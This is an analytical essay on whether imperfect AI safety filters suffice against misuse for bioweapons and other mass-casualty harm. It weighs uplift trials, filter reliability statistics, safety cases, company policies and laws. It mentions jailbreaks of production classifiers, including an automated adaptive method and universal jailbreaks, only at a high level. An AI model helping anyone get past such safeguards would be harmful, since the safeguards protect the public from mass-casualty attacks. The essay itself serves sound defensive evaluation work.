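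In this model, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Even so, most of the added risk comes from people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and much less from biologists with doctorates. A filter that is strong against moderately skilled people would therefore remove a good part of the added risk.

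All of these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate of deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000. An ordinary medical advance could outweigh the risk at the low end of his range, but at the high end, a filter that stopped 98% of the risk would still leave several thousand expected deaths a year.

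### How much an answer helps

The middle factor in the calculation, the chance that the model's help makes the difference, has the most new evidence. The help is large on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the assisted novices, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

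*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result for whole plans. People with a little scientific training planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some using a search engine and others an Amazon model that had not yet been released. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as highly as expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons. An effect that did not meet the study's criteria could still exist in the other three fields, but the result is a reason not to assume that every expert-sounding answer adds to what a search engine offers.

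*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test, which took place in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

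So few people finished that the trial could have missed a considerable effect. In a later analysis that pooled results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model.

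Experts disagree about whether the need for hands-on skill protects the world whatever a chatbot says, and a reanalysis from November 2026 has weakened the trial's support for that view. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with models as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of these went on to succeed, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen a combination and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies.

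The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that some of the errors came from the models, and that 2026 models no longer make them. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND. Its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

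Even a large improvement in laboratory success would raise the overall risk by proportionally less, because an attacker still needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters before the trial's results were in, and 65 of them again afterwards. The result surprised them, as their median forecast had been that 27% of the people with models would succeed. They put the yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.7%, up from 0.3%, when asked to imagine a later trial in which models made success five times as likely.

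Opinions about the present danger vary. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity and is more concerned about specialised models trained on DNA, according to a Greek report (Enikos' *New York Times*, 2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Irish Times that the coming year might bring a real, society-wide bioweapon incident (The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The trials support Endy's view for models of mid-2025, but they provide little evidence about the models people use now, so they are a poor basis for reassurance when the stakes are this high.

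### If attackers can go elsewhere

Defenders of imperfect filters often argue that a determined person can use a search engine, a less protected product or an open model. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge research found Boko Haram militants had used several AI products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), including to design explosive devices.

A broken filter can do less harm if a substitute for the model is freely available. Suppose that, of 10,000 people planning some attack, ten would succeed with the help of the best model, eight with a weaker model and five with a search engine. Denying everyone the best model would prevent two attacks if the weaker one is freely available, and five if it is not.

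The availability of weaker models makes a filter failure less harmful, but it reduces the value of the filter by the same amount. If a weaker model were just as useful to attackers, blocking requests to the best one would prevent nothing, and users whose harmless requests were blocked would lose out for no benefit. Anyone who relies on this argument is saying that the capability is not dangerous to release, in which case a strict filter is hard to justify. Anthropic made a similar argument in the dispute over Fable 5, when it showed that weaker models could produce the same results as the reported jailbreak.

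The reply that attackers can use other models is weakest for the newest models, because companies build them to do what others cannot. Even if an open model catches up in a year, a filter on today's best model gives laboratories, DNA suppliers and public health agencies that year to prepare. Narayanan and colleagues are right that society has to prepare for models without safeguards anyway, but preparation takes time, so a filter that only delays attackers can still be very valuable if others use the delay.

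### Attackers who give up

Most of the people a filter stops are probably not the most dangerous, but many would-be attackers never become dangerous because the work is tedious. Righetti allows for this in his model, where people with science degrees are twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI has made it easier, at 0.06 attempts per million capable people a year instead of 0.03. By the same reasoning, a filter that makes help hard to get should reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. In the invented example, halving the attempts would cut the expected number of attacks from 0.01 to 0.005 a year.

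Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about the filter. A filter that looks strong will discourage people who could have broken it, and a news report about an easy jailbreak will encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. Deterrence also works better when a failed attempt has consequences. Someone who risks losing their account or being visited by the police has more reason to give up than someone who gets a polite refusal and can immediately rephrase the question.

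People who keep trying despite a filter will on average be more skilled or more committed than those who give up, so as the number of attempts falls, each success becomes more likely to lead to harm. A developer who counts the drop in attempts but assumes that this likelihood stays the same will overestimate how much the filter reduces risk. Deterrence still helps as long as most of the added danger comes from people of moderate skill, as in Righetti's model.

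### False confidence

The design principle *Good Security Now*, which goes back to work by Garfinkel in 2005, counters an old objection in computer security that an imperfect measure can be worse than none because people rely on it and are caught out when it fails. When a flawed security feature is withheld, people assume they are protected anyway or try to put together something of their own, rather than becoming careful.

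This is a good answer for products that people would use anyway. With AI filters, the people most likely to be misled are the developers and officials who decide on a release, and they can wait. In the earlier example, the model saves 200 lives a year. If each attack kills 10,000 people and the expected toll without a filter is 5,000 deaths a year, the developer would withhold the model. With a filter believed to let through 1% of attempts, the expected toll is 100, and release looks right. If the filter really lets through 10%, the toll is 1,000. The filter would then have led to a net loss of 800 lives a year compared with withholding the model, even though it stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

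The error that matters here is misjudging how much the filter lets through. An accurate estimate can be nearly as useful as a better filter, because a developer who knew that the filter missed 10% of what it was meant to block would have withheld the model or added more protection before releasing it.

### Benefits that withholding gives up

Withholding a model also leads to deaths if it would have sped up medical research. The knowledge needed for weapons and for medicine is often the same. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Irish Times that the information someone uses to create a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A society weighing the deaths from an attack should also count the patients who died waiting for a delayed treatment.

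This is a strong argument against banning a model for having an imperfect filter, but a weaker one for giving everyone access to everything the model can do. A company can withhold help with virology from the public while still helping with other subjects, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that give vetted users more access. Suppose ordinary uses and the work of vetted scientists account for 190 of the 200 lives saved. Then only the other ten depend on giving unvetted people filtered access to the dangerous subjects. With 0.01 expected attacks a year, saving ten lives justifies the risk only if an attack would kill fewer than 1,000 people, compared with 20,000 for the full 200.

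It is unclear whether the split is close to 190 to ten. Vetting excludes students, small laboratories and researchers in countries the company does not serve, and some important discoveries could come from them. It also fails if an attacker passes the checks. Even so, the case for open access should count only the additional lives it would save compared with narrower access, whereas the four-premise argument includes all the model's benefits.

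### Three cases

The comparison with social media moderation is apt for offensive text, where an imperfect filter is good enough. A user who spends an hour getting a chatbot to produce racist jokes gets little beyond jokes they could have written without help. If the filter stops 98% of such attempts, the remaining 2% may embarrass the company, and in large numbers they can add to harassment, which a company can handle by removing posts and closing accounts. No single failure is disastrous, the company can patch gaps quickly enough, and a universal jailbreak mainly produces more offensive text. Demanding perfection would be a mistake, because a stricter filter would block novelists, historians and people reporting abuse.

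It is harder to say whether an imperfect filter is good enough for a chatbot talking to someone in a suicidal crisis. The person is usually not an attacker and may not be trying to get past the filter, so the time it takes an expert to find a jailbreak is little guide to that person's safety. The relevant measure is how the system behaves in ordinary conversations, including long ones, with people in distress. If 100,000 people in crisis turned to a chatbot in a year and it avoided making matters worse for 99.9% of them, it would still make matters worse for 100 people.

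Blocking more does not solve this, because a refusal can also do harm. A stricter filter that halved those 100 cases but cut off 5% of everyone else mid-conversation would leave about 5,000 people without the help they had reached out for. Threatening to close accounts makes no sense when the user is the person at risk. Even a user who disguises a question, and so counts as an adversary in the narrow sense, is the person the safeguard is meant to protect.

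Changing the answer is usually better than ending the conversation. A system that recognises the danger can withhold harmful details, stay supportive and help the person reach a crisis line or someone they trust. A false alarm then does the user little harm, so the developer can set a much more sensitive threshold than for an outright block. An imperfect filter is acceptable as one part of such a design, but not if its only response is to end the conversation. Whether chatbots should have these conversations at all depends on how many people they help and harm compared with what those people would otherwise have had, which jailbreak tests cannot measure.

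Whether an imperfect filter is good enough to block help with a mass-casualty weapon depends on the weapon. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. At the invented rate of 0.01 attacks a year, attacks on that scale would cause about one expected death every eight years, and a useful model's benefits could easily outweigh that. An engineered virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, or 25,000 expected deaths a year at the same rate. A filter that attackers get past 1% of the time is clearly worth having against either kind of attack. It is good enough by itself only against the smaller one, unless the model's benefits to unvetted users are enormous or the chance that its help makes the difference is far below the invented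 1 in 1,000.

Other people can lower that chance. RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons, and recommends combining restricted access, screening of the materials a weapon requires, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). If screening stopped nine out of ten attackers who had already got past the filter, the expected number of attacks would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 a year. Screening would still stop nine out of ten during a month when a universal jailbreak was circulating, whereas a better filter would not help. For the few capabilities that could contribute to an epidemic, the present evidence therefore favours keeping them from unvetted users, using the filter to enforce that restriction, and having other barriers in place for when the filter fails.

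## What evidence would justify relying on a filter?

Engineers who put computers in charge of aircraft and industrial plants faced a similar question decades ago, when they had to show that the software would almost never fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained why testing alone could not show this. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

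Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and its engineers have no other reason to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the engineers would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

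Anthropic's production system went through about 1,736 hours of paid attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. By the same formula, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,736 hours against similar attackers, and a 15% chance of lasting another 10,000. (The 3/n rule, which starts from different assumptions, is about equally discouraging.)

Repairing failures as they appear improves reliability less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest take increasingly long to find. In data from some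 large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

Engineers can add other kinds of evidence, such as a good track record. If a company's last four filters all met some standard, and nobody knows anything else about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a five in six chance of meeting it, which is useful but far from near-certainty. Building several versions of a program also helps, though less than one would hope, because an input that defeats one version is probably hard for the others too. Karne found the same pattern in AI monitors. Combining all this evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not to near-certainty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international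 standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Why hostile users make the problem harder

All these calculations assume that test inputs resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. For an autopilot, engineers can record real flights and test on those. If one input in a billion triggers a flaw, that input will be about as rare in service as it was in testing.

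An adaptive attacker who finds a flaw that affects one in a billion ordinary requests will exploit it every time, so its rarity no longer matters. Samples of past traffic also can't include the attacks people will invent after reading about future repairs.

Engineers in other fields compensate for uncertainty with a safety margin. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will also hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity, and filters lack it too. A filter can stop an elaborately disguised request and miss a politely reworded one, so passing a test that looks harder does not guarantee passing one that looks easier.

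Hostile users are easier to deal with in one respect, because they have limited time and money and can give up. If getting past a filter takes more effort than the people it is meant to stop will put in, the filter does not need to run for a billion hours without failing. Testing can provide real evidence that a filter meets this standard.

### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The term comes from industries such as defence. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* applies the idea to AI in five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence.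 In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through these steps for a hypothetical developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm.

The developer first specifies the harm and the attacker. In the example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The case doesn't cover trained scientists or states, so experts must also agree that helping such novices is the only way the model could raise the risk above the developer's threshold. If the model would also significantly help trained scientists or states, the developer needs a separate argument.

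The next question is how much effort the filter must withstand. Clymer and colleagues start from the expected harm a developer will accept and ask how much delay would keep the risk within that limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices a year begin a project. With an unguarded model, anyone who works for 30 days has a 10% chance of causing an attack, and half of the novices would work that long. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one a year. If only one novice in 20 would keep going for 90 days, a filter that adds 60 days to the project cuts this to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 a year. A developer whose limit is 0.1 attacks a year therefore needs a filter that adds at least 60 days to a novice's project.

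The developer then tests the filter with red-teamers who have at least the skill and resources of the attackers. Threat experts write a set of requests that covers the whole project. The red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's). The developer then plots requests answered against hours spent for each red-teamer. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers with proven skill, large rewards for success and no shares in the company. Red-teamers should also be able to use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

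Account bans need to be tested separately, because constantly banning the red team would leave it little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust it for methods the team cannot legally try.

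An "uplift model" converts these times into expected harm, the product of attempts, success rates and damage:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral repeats the calculation in the example for every possible project length and adds up the results. The filter lowers p(t) by slowing attackers down. A novice who sends ten requests a day needs 30 days for 300 requests. If getting those 300 answered also takes 60 days of evading safeguards, the novice reaches on day 90 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 30. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

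The last step is to set the conditions for withdrawing approval. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the 60-day delay, and the expected number of attacks would return to about one a year, ten times the limit. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release. If the team's results suggest that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

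A month can be fast enough when each project lasts for months, because the harm takes time to build up. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold under their example settings. They optimistically assumed that news of the jailbreak would not attract more attackers. They concede that a month is an arbitrary choice and would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a problem they leave open. This kind of safety case therefore suits biological weapons better than hacking.

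The condition should be specific enough that nobody can argue about whether it applies. Anthropic and the US government had no such condition to settle their dispute over Fable 5.

### What the developer measures and what it guesses

The calculation looks precise, but only some of its inputs come from experiments:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Measured by the red team |
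| Time lost to account bans | Partly measured, then adjusted by experts |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Estimated by experts from tests of the model's abilities |
| Requests a novice would send per day | Estimated by experts from the same tests |
| Chance of success without AI | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts a year | Judged by experts |
| How long attackers are willing to work | Judged by experts |
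| Damage from a successful attack | Judged by experts |

The estimate can easily depend more on the judged inputs than on the measured ones. In the example, suppose 60 people a year make an attempt instead of 20, and 15% of them would work for 90 days instead of 5%. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.9 a year, even if the red team measured the filter's strength correctly. More red-teaming cannot reduce the uncertainty about how many people will try or how long they will persist.

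Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic values for all of them, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Experiments also cannot determine how much expected harm is acceptable.

The method is still much better than simply stating that a filter is robust, because critics can see which number the release depends on and dispute it. For example, if a release is acceptable only when fewer than 20 people a year make an attempt, intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts that the developer does not.

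### What developers require of themselves

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for evaluating and mitigating severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for strong safeguards on dangerous capabilities, but none sets a maximum failure rate for filters or specifies the attacker resources a filter must withstand.

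Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, version 3.0 recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to get around reliably and sustainably. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but declines to guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers".

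The policy does specify who the attackers are. For models that could help create weapons far more harmful than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, the recommended standard is that even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises less: protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses.

For the weaker class of weapons, the plan also sets a minimum standard of classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is more concrete than "a strong argument", but it is a low standard, given how quickly participants in the public test broke an early version. It is also hard to check, because bounties produce too few failures to compare two filters reliably.

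Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. The company promises regular public risk reports and hopes outsiders will review them. But version 3.0 of its policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically speed up research, which for now means AI research. A model that crossed only the biological threshold would not require outside review. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request a review, according to Anthropic (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July.

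The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability in a dangerous field. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no numerical limit on how likely such harm may be. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI tests models against stated numbers of attempts, but the framework does not use any of those numbers as a pass mark for release.

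Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a company governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". This again leaves the amount of risk, and the attacker's effort, to the company's judgement.

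Companies have a fair reason to avoid a fixed numerical standard, because a poor test is easy to pass and developers would optimise for it. But without any number, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has lowered its standard under commercial pressure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends a sensible compromise in which companies report results on shared tests, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model is afterwards and how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Companies would report these results for every major way of accessing the model, since its safeguards may be weaker on some platforms. The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand.

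### A floor for every model

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids the hardest part of the problem by requiring a model to withstand only attacks that other companies already know how to stop. Under the standard, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) define in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a developer should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or readily discoverable attack from a listed family can reliably get operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

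The list's 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, combine into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. If a filter fails this test, that is strong evidence that its security is poor.

A pass is much weaker evidence. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of 100 million combinations and none was a universal jailbreak, up to 300,000 combinations (0.3%) could still be. The expert-built attacks make such a large number less plausible, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

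The Minimal Standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that defeated Anthropic's classifiers. A model could therefore meet the standard in full and still be vulnerable to that method. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model, and they plan to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

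A floor like this is still useful to a buyer who cannot run a safety case. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it for the AI products they buy. Governments would have to repeat the test for each new version and each domain. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

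### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to test. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and, in many cases, for independent outside evaluation. METR has drafted an example framework based mainly on that chapter. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how many hours of attack a filter must withstand.

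California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. It does not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

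GovAI points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. The frameworks' vagueness is therefore a legal problem too. If a company has promised only a strong argument, a regulator enforcing that promise has to decide what counts as strong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety practices. Auditors could at least check whether the red team was skilled and independent, and whether the company would restrict access within its own deadline.

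### When the evidence falls short

A developer who cannot make a convincing case for the filter has other options.

The developer can restrict the dangerous capability to vetted users. The GovAI report recommends vetted-access programmes for researchers, with extra oversight to make up for looser filters. The main limit is that vetting reveals little about intentions, so the developer also needs evidence about how well the vetting works, for instance from a red team that tries to obtain or borrow an approved account.

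A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. If this works, the developer can argue that the model is unable to help, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability safety case, and the filter matters much less. The main limit is that the model can regain the knowledge. A user can paste in a scientific paper, a search tool can find one, and a capable model may work out some of the missing steps from the general science it still knows. Removing enough material to prevent this would also make the model less useful for medicine.

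A developer can send flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The main limitation is that a jailbreak the filter misses still reaches the strong model. Sending all requests on a subject such as virology to the weaker model reduces this problem, because it is easier to recognise a question about virology than a malicious one. But legitimate virologists then lose access to the strong model.

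Controls outside the model, such as checking orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, do not depend on the filter. In Clymer and colleagues' model, such measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, while a filter increases the time an attempt takes. DNA screening works only if the attacker needs to order DNA and every available supplier screens properly, and it does nothing against chemical weapons or hacking. For hacking, the AI Security Institute gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure, which has to happen before attackers find the flaws.
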